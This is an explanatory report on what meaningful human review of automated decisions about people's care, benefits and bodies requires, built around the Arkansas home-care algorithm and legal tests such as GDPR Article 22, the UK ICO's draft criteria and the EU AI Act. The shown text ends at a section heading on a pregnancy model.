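# Human Review of AI Decisions About People's Bodies and Rights: What Meaningful Oversight Requires

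## What "human in the loop" means and which decisions are at stake

A human in the loop is a person who must act before an automated output takes effect on someone. Public bodies, insurers and care providers often promise such a person when they use software to help decide who gets home care, which treatment an insurer pays for, whether a child stays with its family or whether a suspect goes home from the police station. They make much the same promise whether the software is a machine-learning model trained on past cases or a list of rules written by hand. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that people increasingly use the phrase "human in the loop" to imply safety, and that it obscures what the human in a particular decision does.

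In the US state of Arkansas, a nurse met with applicants for home care both before and after the state automated the decision. After the change, the nurse could no longer alter the result.

### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

ARChoices is an Arkansas programme under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. It pays for aides who bathe, dress and feed people whose disabilities are severe enough for a nursing home, so that they can stay in their homes. For years, a nurse from the Department of Human Services (DHS) visited each person, asked questions and set the weekly hours. In 2013 the questionnaire grew from about 30 questions to more than 280, but the nurse still set the hours, according to *ARChoices*, a handout from Legal Aid of Arkansas, the non-profit law firm that sued the state. In January 2016, DHS stopped having nurses set the hours and adopted a method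 called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). DHS explains in *Court Ordered Information*, a page that a judge made it publish, that the federal government had approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool.

Under RUGs, the nurse still asked all the questions and typed in the answers. For everyday tasks such as eating or using the toilet, the answer was a score from 0 (independent) to 6 (total dependence). Other items covered diagnoses, treatments and devices such as ventilators. A flowchart of about 16 pages used only about 60 of the items to sort the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours of care. For some people, a 3 instead of a 4 on a single item meant dozens fewer hours a month. The classification came from university researchers, but DHS drew up the table of hours itself. According to Legal Aid, DHS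 admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind the table.

The old rules had allowed up to 56 hours a week for younger adults and 48 for older ones. Under the algorithm, most recipients got fewer than 40, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* (2018). A DHS review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, roughly 4,000 people, had lost hours. Others gained, and the state argued that the old method had invited favouritism. But DHS gave no figures on the size of the cuts or the gains, so outsiders can't determine the net effect. The plaintiffs who later sued in state court alleged an average loss of 43%, according to *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), a summary on the legal information site Justia. They had sought out a lawyer, so they were probably among the worst hit.

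The plaintiffs said that as a result of the cuts they went without food, sat in soiled clothing, missed treatments and faced a higher risk of falls, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2017). They also described missed turnings; a person who cannot move in bed develops pressure sores unless someone turns them. Kevin De Liban, the plaintiffs' lawyer, reports such sores in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. These accounts all come from one side of a lawsuit, but the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts, and with it the finding that the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot undo.

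The technical errors came out at a federal trial in October 2016. Legal Aid's *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reported that the new system cut Ethel Jacobs's care from 46 hours a week to 35. She was 90, had advanced dementia, could not leave her bed and used a feeding tube. During the trial, Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who invented the algorithms, worked through her assessment and found that the software had put her in too mild a category. The vendor had installed a version that left out problems with diabetes. Fries later estimated that the omission had worked against about 19% of recipients, though he considered the choice of version a marginal call and would not call it an error. A separate mistake in the coding of cerebral palsy led to wrong calculations for hundreds of people, most of whom were given too few hours, and the vendor's president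 accepted that this mistake was the company's fault. DHS was poorly placed to notice either problem, since its senior officials had testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could.

None of the court rulings decided how many hours of care anyone needed. The federal judge found for Jacobs because DHS had not properly told her why her hours fell, but dismissed her claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards, according to Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). In May 2018 a state judge barred the use of RUGs throughout Arkansas because the public notice of the new rule had not mentioned the change of method. De Liban writes that a court threw the algorithm out, which is a fair description of that ruling, but DHS then brought the method back through an emergency rule. The judge held the department in contempt, and the state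 Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding and held the emergency rule valid, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

De Liban writes in the second part of *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that the state moved to a simpler system in 2019, which classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care. That led to another lawsuit and a settlement. DHS agreed, among other things, to continue benefits automatically while a person appealed, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

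### Who was in the loop

The output is what a system produces. In Arkansas it was a group and the hours that went with it; other systems may produce a risk score, a flag, a summary or a draft decision. DHS was the deployer, the organisation that uses a system in its own decisions. The researchers and the software vendor were providers, who built the system, and Jacobs was the affected person. A reviewer is someone whose job is to examine an output and accept, change or reject it. There seems to have been no reviewer between the algorithm and Jacobs.

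From 2013 to 2015 Arkansas used decision support, in which a nurse made the decision after consulting the results of a long electronic questionnaire. From 2016 it used automated decision-making, which means reaching a decision about a person by technical means without meaningful human involvement. This still counts as automated decision-making even though a human typed in every answer and the algorithm was a flowchart with no machine learning. Human involvement is meaningful if the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result (the law has its own versions of this test).

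A related set of terms comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until the person acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the output takes effect and nobody can stop it. The Arkansas nurse is hard to classify, because the nurse influenced the process before the hours were set but was out of the loop when they were. Hearing officers could reverse a cut on appeal, but by De Liban's count only nine of 196 appellants won in one period before the federal ruling.

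Even a person who is properly in the loop may control less than the phrase suggests. Content moderators on social networks decide whether a post stays up, but software chooses which posts they review, as Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out. Similarly, a benefits caseworker might review every refusal a system proposes but never see the people it failed to invite to apply.

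### Decisions about bodies

Bodily autonomy is a person's control over their own body, including treatment, care, reproduction and physical liberty. The 2021 report *My Body Is My Own*, from the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA), the UN agency for sexual and reproductive health, describes it as the power to make choices about one's body without fear of violence and without someone else deciding. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights interprets the right to health to include control over one's health and body, and freedom from medical treatment without consent. In Europe, bodily autonomy is protected mostly by the right to private life, which the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted to cover physical and psychological integrity.

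These formulas mostly emphasize a right to be left alone, but someone like Jacobs was harmed by being left alone. A person who cannot get out of bed without an aide controls her body only during the hours the aide is there. The UN disability convention fits this situation better because it includes a right to the personal assistance a person needs to live in the community. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it.

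Home care is one of many services in which an AI output can affect someone's body. Hospitals and insurers decide on treatment, including contraception, abortion and maternity care, and psychiatric services can hold and medicate people against their will. Benefits offices' decisions can determine whether people can pay for food and medicine. Child-protection agencies decide where a child lives. Police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART, which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending and so influenced who faced charges and who could enter a rehabilitation programme. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a scale to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. The Durham and Basque examples come from *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions.

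The dangerous mistake differs between services. A risk score that is too high can keep a suspect in custody needlessly, while one that is too low can leave a woman without protection from a violent partner. A reviewer therefore can't rely on a fixed habit, such as always choosing a more lenient option than the system proposes.

### Why anyone wants a human there

The most common reason to put a human in the loop is to reduce errors. Another is to show respect for the affected person by having someone consider them as an individual. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price call this the dignitary role in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They distinguish it from accountability, which means that somebody answers for the decision. They also list less flattering roles, such as the "warm body" who is kept in the loop to preserve a human job.

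An arrangement can serve one of these purposes and fail the others. After 2016, a nurse came to the person's house, asked how they managed and listened, which is a good part of what respect requires. But the nurse could not correct an error in the hours of care and was not accountable for them. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, pleaded with the assessor who told her that her care would be cut from 56 hours a week to 32. By her account, neither of them understood why. Telling her in person may not have been more respectful than sending a letter.

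Suppose that DHS had hired two analysts to recalculate a random sample of cases by hand. They would have had a good chance of finding the diabetes problem and correcting it for hundreds of people without meeting any of them. Their review would have served accuracy but not respect. Or suppose that a senior official had signed every notice. The recipients could have named the official in a lawsuit, but signing the notices would not have caught any errors. The official might have been only what Crootof, Kaminski and Price call a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs blame for a system that someone else controls.

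The purposes can also conflict. Fries defends the algorithm as a way of allocating care that is backed by studies, and regards the earlier method as irrational. If he is right, nurses using their own discretion might have treated people more personally but less consistently, and perhaps made more mistakes. Recipients reply that the state never produced evidence of the favouritism it alleged. The dispute cannot be settled without data on how well each method matched hours to need.

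What the human needs also depends on the purpose of the oversight. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. It recommends that oversight meant to prevent ethically bad outcomes give people understanding and a real choice, while oversight meant only to improve performance may work with less of both. A deployer should therefore write down the purpose before designing anything.

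### Automation bias and quasi-automation

Even if Arkansas had let nurses change the hours, they might have left them alone because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes psychologists' description of it as using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This is not simply laziness, because a reviewer who has checked several hundred outputs and found them all correct has a sensible reason to spend attention elsewhere. The reviewer then gives the next output the same glance as the others, even when it is wrong.

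Reviewers can also defer too readily to systems without machine learning, maybe even more so. Avola, a Dutch benefits tool, is listed in a public algorithm register as decision support, with the caseworker having the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) includes a hazard analysis of how that safeguard could fail. In one scenario, a data check goes wrong, and the caseworker approves the erroneous recommendation because the tool seems merely to apply the law. An eligible person then gets nothing. This scenario is hypothetical, but the Arkansas flowchart, with its missing diabetes items, shows that the first step is realistic.

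When acceptance becomes routine, humans serve as a rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated system. Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control* (2019) calls this quasi-automation, and one of its three examples is border searches based on airline passenger records. The EDPS uses the word more loosely, for human decisions influenced by a recommendation, which would include much ordinary professional work. Wagner's narrower sense is more useful for judging a review because it identifies the cases where removing the human would change almost nothing. Still, the EDPS draws a sensible practical rule from its version, which is that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the deployer should presume that the decision is automated and protect people accordingly.

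### Four conditions, and the Arkansas nurse

Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and ask what a person would need in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant change to the system or its effects. Watching is not enough, and neither are "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
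- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can defeat this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions may meet the other conditions and use them to do harm.

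Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. If they are right, the official who signs notices without being able to change them is not morally responsible for the decisions, even if the organisation chart implies otherwise. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting, which is what someone setting up a review most needs to know.

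The Arkansas nurse probably had fitting intentions. The state's claims of favouritism suggest otherwise, but they concerned the years when nurses set the hours, and recipients disputed them. There is also no sign that nurses lacked self-control as Sterz and colleagues define it. But the EDPS restates this condition as agency, the ability to override the system when appropriate, and the nurse did not have that. The EDPS's stricter reading is a better guide for an employer, but it overlaps so much with causal power that a checklist should separate whether the override exists from whether the person is free and alert enough to use it.

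The nurse had only partial epistemic access. Nobody else in the process had seen the person's kitchen, bed and bathroom, and a nurse with last year's plan could see that a woman with advanced dementia and a feeding tube was about to lose 11 hours of care a week. But the nurse did not know how the answers determined the hours, and neither did anyone higher up in the department.

The arrangement failed because the nurse had too little causal power over the result. The nurse's scores did affect it, sometimes enormously, but a nurse who thought 35 hours was too few could have raised the number only by recording something untrue, and would have had to guess which item to change. Permission to depart from the result might have helped Jacobs, but more training or more conscientious nurses would not have. In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a press extract on the website of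 the University of Michigan's health-policy institute (IHPI), Fries says he advises giving humans some room to adjust.

In June 2018 an official of the federal agency that runs Medicaid wrote that it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. De Liban objected that Arkansas had combined an electronic assessment with the nurse's discretion before 2016, and that no federal regulation required an algorithm. Because the state judge had barred the formula and the federal official had ruled out discretion, DHS, which had 870 applications waiting, said that it had no way to assess anyone.

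## The legal tests a human review must pass

In the European Union, the Arkansas cuts would have fallen under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article restricts decisions that software makes about people without real human involvement. Ethel Jacobs's lawyers had no such rule to invoke, and won by challenging the notice that DHS had sent her.

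### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision about a person, it rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone), and it has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. A cut in home care has legal effects because it changes what the person is entitled to, so a dispute about the Arkansas system would have depended on whether the cut rested solely on automated processing.

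Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three situations in which an organisation may still automate such a decision: a contract makes it necessary, a law permits it, or the person explicitly consents. For public services, a law is usually the only realistic option, because few claimants have a contract with the benefits office and consent means little from someone who would otherwise go without care. The rules are stricter for health data, which almost every decision about care or treatment uses. An organisation may base a solely automated decision on health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

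Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, describes two points at which a human can enter this scheme. A reviewer who acts before the decision takes effect can take it out of Article 22, because it is then no longer solely automated. If the reviewer steps in afterwards, at the affected person's request, the review is a safeguard for a decision that remains automated. The same caseworker might do both jobs, but the earlier review relieves the organisation of duties, so the organisation has a reason to overstate how much the caseworker does at that stage.

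According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), joint guidelines from European data protection regulators warn that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". A token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

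The rule does not require reviewers to disagree. A caseworker who studies every file and accepts every recommendation has still made the decisions. But accepting every recommendation without studying the files would produce the same outcomes, so an organisation that wants to rely on the caseworker's review needs evidence of how it was done.

### When a score is already the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one organisation ran the software and another employed the human. A German bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms and withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied a probability that the person would repay, and that the bank made the decision.

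The Court held in this case (C-634/21) that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score worked. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

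This means a human signature at the end may not help a deployer if the real choice was made earlier. The Court did not say how much reliance on a system's output is too much. The obvious evidence is the override rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers change, but a rate near zero could mean either that reviewers follow the system blindly or that it is usually right. A high rate is also a concern, because the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) warns that a system that often needs human correction to work properly should not be in production.

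The judgment concerned a private score and a private contract, but the AP has applied Article 22 in a similar way to the Dutch tax authority, which uses software to flag tax returns for closer inspection. In its October 2024 advice, the AP accepted that the tax authority could do this without a special law, provided that it addresses the risk of discrimination beforehand and checks for it periodically (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). A person must also meaningfully assess the case before a flag has significant consequences, and the flag must not have other significant effects on its own.

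The AP then asked the tax authority which tools it had. There were more than 100, the oldest from the mid-1990s, and only a few had involved machine learning. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the tax authority claimed that more than three quarters of them involved human intervention and admitted that nearly 15% had none. The AP told the tax authority to find out whether the intervention was meaningful and to send a plan by December 2025.

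### The Dutch guidance, item by item

The AP published its final guidance on meaningful intervention in July 2025. It covers four areas: people, technology and design, process, and governance (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Better decision-making with AI*, 2025). The March consultation draft covered the same four areas in detail. The AP describes the draft as an aid and not a checklist, since not every item fits every process.

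Under people, the draft has three items.

- Reviewers should be able to consider all relevant factors, including information that the algorithm lacks. A fraud tool may flag a huge sum that a human would recognise as a misplaced comma, or an empty address field that is empty because the person's address is protected.
- They need discretion, meaning room to respond to the individual case in a way that a score cannot. The organisation's own interests can squeeze this out, for example if an insurer's staff hear that they should not decide for the policyholder too often.
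- They need competence. They should be able to make the decision without the algorithm and understand roughly how it reaches its results. Where no one person has both kinds of knowledge, the AP suggests a team.

The part on technology starts with automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion, which is unjustified distrust of an algorithm that performs well. The draft then covers the interface (a risk score in red suggests guilt), the amount of data, its context (a reviewer can learn little from a bare score of 0.5), and the order in which data appear, because people fixate on what they see first. To keep reviews from becoming routine, the AP suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers cannot assume that every case deserves suspicion.

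Process covers timing, workload, authority and support. A reviewer who only checks a finished result has less influence than one who contributes earlier, though a thorough analysis at the end can still be meaningful. The AP sets no minimum time per case, but treats daily targets as a warning sign. On authority, it cites Polish employment offices that used an algorithm to profile unemployed people. Staff could correct a profile, but according to their handbook, the system recorded every change. They rarely made corrections because they feared punishment for mistakes. Support can mean a confidential adviser, or colleagues who share responsibility for a difficult decision.

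Governance is meant to keep responsibility with the organisation instead of the individual reviewer. The AP recommends having a written policy, giving reviewers a say in the design, and training them on how often the algorithm is wrong, among other things. It also recommends counting complaints and testing, which can include planting wrong outputs to see whether reviewers notice. The AP adds that monitoring can make reviewers more timid, as the Polish example suggests.

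The draft guidance sets no pass mark and does not bind a court, so an organisation could answer most of its questions well and still lose a case. But the questions are a good indication of what an investigator will ask.

### The Uber fine

On 17 August 2026 the AP imposed its largest penalty so far, fining Uber €824,990,000 for suspending drivers automatically, with no human review, when software suspected fraud or customers rated them too low. Drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently. In its statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*, the AP called these decisions fully automated and noted that drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. The case began in France with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to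 a "complete absence of human intervention".

The events took place between 2020 and 2022. Uber says that its current policies include human review, that drivers can contest a suspension, and that automated systems alone no longer close accounts permanently, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). The company plans to appeal, and courts do not always uphold large privacy fines. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* notes that a Luxembourg court sent a €746 million fine against Amazon back to the regulator.

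Because nobody reviewed the suspensions, the fine doesn't show how much review would have been enough. In a separate lawsuit by drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that Uber employees had been involved in some deactivations for alleged fraud, but that their part was not much more than symbolic. It therefore treated those decisions as automated.

### The United Kingdom since February 2026

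The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles apply to decisions from 5 February 2026 onwards. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions based on sensitive data such as health data. For the rest, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers adjust the rules. Under the original bill, their powers included determining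 when meaningful involvement has taken place, as Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* explained.

So a UK lender can now automate many decisions that an EU lender can't. A hospital or disability-benefits office gains much less freedom, because its decisions usually involve health data, and automating those still requires explicit consent or a legal basis backed by a substantial public interest.

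Meaningful involvement matters in both cases, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK privacy regulator, has proposed a test for it. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
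- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. In separate material for recruiters, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* makes the same point: an employer that looks only at high-scoring applicants has automated the rejection of everyone else. The organisation should also keep a record of how the human took part.

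The draft covers a case much like the Arkansas nurse's. The ICO still regards a decision as automated if a human only enters data and the system then decides. The draft is less clear about simple rules. The ICO does not count a system as making a decision if it applies a rule that a human has already set, such as a business's list of accepted payment cards. Humans had set all the rules in the Arkansas flowchart, but the flowchart used them to evaluate a person's health and abilities. That looks much more like a decision than refusing a payment card, though a benefits office with a similar tool might argue otherwise.

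The ICO's criteria concern what the reviewer can do and what they actually consider. Under the EDPS's standard, oversight is meaningful only if it improves the quality of the decisions. A conscientious reviewer with full authority could pass the ICO's test but fail the EDPS's by changing more correct outputs than wrong ones.

The ICO published its test for consultation on 31 March 2026, and the test was still a draft in June. The final version will contribute to a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

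In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further than a code and called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. It criticised AI developers' freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and noted that those organisations often have less chance of spotting the risks. It concluded that merely having a human in the loop is not enough, and that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Crick advises a UK government department on science but writes in a personal capacity.

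The committee also recommended prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a duty to tell people when and why an organisation uses AI (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). These recommendations are not law. The government had two months to reply, but the deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

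### The duty to inquire

A UK public body that shows its caseworkers really do decide falls outside Articles 22A to 22D, but it must still follow the ordinary law on how officials make decisions. Part of that law comes from a case about a 1976 order by the education secretary, which required the council of Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out a plan to end selective secondary schooling. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled the order unlawful. Lord Diplock framed the issue as whether the minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

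The Tameside duty applies to whoever formally takes the decision, whatever advice they had. An official who relies on an AI recommendation would therefore need enough information to answer the legal question of whether the person qualifies for the benefit, rather than whether their score is high. If the file contradicts the recommendation, or if the official knows that the tool does badly with certain conditions, a reasonable step might be to phone the claimant or ask for a medical report.

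The duty is weaker than it sounds, because the courts largely let the public body decide how much to inquire and step in only if no reasonable body could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The duty also doesn't bind private insurers in their ordinary business.

South Wales Police used facial recognition software to compare faces in crowds with a watchlist, and officers checked each match before acting. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had still breached a related duty, the duty of public bodies to consider equality, because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not accept the officers' checks as a substitute for investigating this, and remarked that humans also make mistakes, particularly when identifying people.

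### The EU AI Act

The GDPR and the Tameside duty both fall on the organisation that makes the decision, while the EU's AI Act also puts duties on the system's provider. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when something goes wrong, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

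Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, suspend use if a serious risk appears, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If such rules had applied in Arkansas, the vendor would have had to explain the tool's limits, and DHS would have needed overseers who understood them.

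The Act lists the uses it treats as high-risk. They include systems that public authorities use to assess whether someone is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The list also covers emergency triage of patients and police tools that estimate someone's risk of reoffending or becoming a victim of crime, so it includes systems like those in Durham and the Basque Country. For life and health insurance, it mentions risk assessment and pricing but not the refusal of a particular treatment. It doesn't name child-protection scores either, so their status depends on whether they help decide on a service or only on an investigation. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people.

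The Act leaves out some software that the GDPR covers, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only execute rules written by humans. A flowchart like the one in Arkansas would probably fall outside the Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR would cover it if it made decisions automatically.

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Until then, Article 22 remains the main EU-wide rule on human involvement in these decisions, and it will continue to apply alongside the Act afterwards.

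### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement when the stakes are higher. It covers federal departments that use a system to make or support administrative decisions, so a department can't avoid it by calling a tool "decision support". The department assigns each system an impact level from I to IV and publishes the assessment. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, the department must define points at which humans intervene, and a human must make the final decision. The directive doesn't bind the provinces, which run most health and social care.

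The United States has no general equivalent, and some state laws require little. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes a 2025 Virginia law that requires only some human involvement in critical criminal justice decisions, and a Kentucky law that requires human review depending on the risk or the use.

Medical treatment is an exception, because several states reserve certain decisions for clinicians. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, governs health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. That reviewer must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software must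 not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators can inspect it. The law still lets insurers approve treatment automatically, which makes sense because a mistaken approval rarely harms the patient.

SB 1120 specifies who must decide and what they must consider, but not how long they must spend on each decision. It also doesn't apply to employers that insure their own staff, because federal law largely exempts those employers' health plans from state rules.

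Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 covering AI used in important decisions, such as those about healthcare, housing and jobs. It included a right to appeal to a human where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to take effect in January 2027.

### A benefit stopped in a minute

| Rule | Who must review | When | With what powers | What proof |
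|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Someone competent to decide the case | Before the decision takes effect | Change or reject the output after considering all relevant data | The organisation must be able to show that it complied, in no fixed form |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D, with the ICO's draft test | A trained person who understands the system's logic and limits | Before the decision takes effect, in every case | Alter the decision | A record of how the person took part |
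| Tameside duty (UK public bodies) | The official who formally decides | Before deciding | Seek the information that is missing | Evidence of what the official knew and asked |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26, from 2 December 2027 | People with competence, training, authority and support | While the system is in use | Disregard, override or reverse an output; stop the system | Logs kept for at least six months |
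| Canada's directive, levels III and IV | A human official | At defined points and at the final decision | Make the final decision | Documented decisions and a published impact assessment |
| California's SB 1120 | A physician or other competent licensed professional | Before care is denied, delayed or modified as not medically necessary | Decide on the patient's own record | Written procedures and a tool open to inspection |

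Suppose a machine-learning tool recommends stopping a disabled man's benefit, and a caseworker approves the recommendation after one minute. At that pace, the caseworker could approve more than 400 such recommendations in a seven-hour day.

None of these rules makes a one-minute review unlawful in itself. If the tool flags that the claimant has died, a minute may be enough for the caseworker to confirm it in the official register. But if the tool has inferred from a pattern in the man's records that he can now work, nobody can read his medical file and weigh it against that inference in a minute. In that case, the caseworker has probably considered only the recommendation.

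In the EU, the stop would then very likely count as solely automated. If the office follows the tool almost every time, the man could also argue, by analogy with SCHUFA, that the recommendation itself was the decision. The office would need a law that permits automated stops and protects the people affected. Because the tool used health data, that law would also have to serve a substantial public interest. Without such a law, the stop would breach Article 22 even if the man can work.

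In the UK, the review would fail the ICO's draft test for much the same reason. The office would again need a legal basis for using the health data, and would have to give the man the safeguards in Article 22C. If it persuaded a court that the caseworker's involvement was meaningful, he could still argue under Tameside that nobody had made reasonable inquiries into whether he could work.

The other rules would protect him less. The AI Act would treat the tool as high-risk from December 2027, and the office would struggle to show that it had given its overseers the necessary support if their workload left them a minute per case. In Canada, a federal office could point out that a human had made the final decision, though the man could still challenge that decision in court as unreasonable. SB 1120 wouldn't apply, because stopping a cash benefit is not a denial of medical care.

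Much would depend on the office's records. The caseworker's approval shows only that someone clicked a button. The EDPS checklist, written for EU institutions as a self-assessment and not a compliance test, suggests better evidence: a job description that expressly allows overrides, a maximum workload per shift, a log of every override, and regular audits of a sample of decisions. In this man's case, the most useful record would show whether the caseworker opened his medical file.

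## Deciding whether to use the system and where human judgement enters

Before designing a review, a deployer has to decide whether to use the system. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue in *Rethinking the Loop* (2025) that the most effective way to limit harm from algorithms in public benefits is to ask whether an algorithm suits the situation, and not to use one if it doesn't.

The promise of a human reviewer makes it easy to skip the question of whether to use the system. The London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which works for London's councils, noticed that councils were naming an officer as the human in the loop for their AI tools. Its 2025 post *Humans in the Loop*, which shares a title with the law professors' article, warns that this can create what the researcher Ben Green calls "a false sense of security". A council might then adopt a riskier tool than it would have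 accepted without the officer. LOTI raised this as a concern to investigate and did not count how often it happens.

### Five questions to ask before adoption

For decisions about someone's body, a deployer should be able to answer these questions in writing:

- Can the harm be reversed? Arkansas could restore hours of care, but not undo a pressure sore. If a mistake can't be undone, the review has to come before the output takes effect.
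- Does delay itself do harm? A woman who has just reported a violent partner can't wait two weeks for a second opinion. In such cases the office can grant protection at once and review afterwards.
- Did the person consent, and could they have refused without losing the service?
- Is the decisive information in the data? If the answer depends on something that nobody recorded, the reviewer must be able to go and find it out.
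- Is the purpose lawful? It helps to imagine a system that never makes a mistake and ask whether the office would be allowed to use that one.

The answers affect the decision in different ways. An unlawful purpose rules the system out whatever the other answers are, because a reviewer who corrected every error would only make an unlawful scheme more accurate. Missing information usually rules it out too, unless the reviewer has the time and means to collect it. Irreversible harm and harmful delay mostly determine at what point in the process a person should review the decision. Lack of consent matters less where a law properly authorises the decision, as in child protection.

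Refusing to use a system also has drawbacks, as the backlog of applications in Arkansas showed. A deployer should therefore compare the system with what would happen without it, including the mistakes that unaided staff make.

### The Salta pregnancy model

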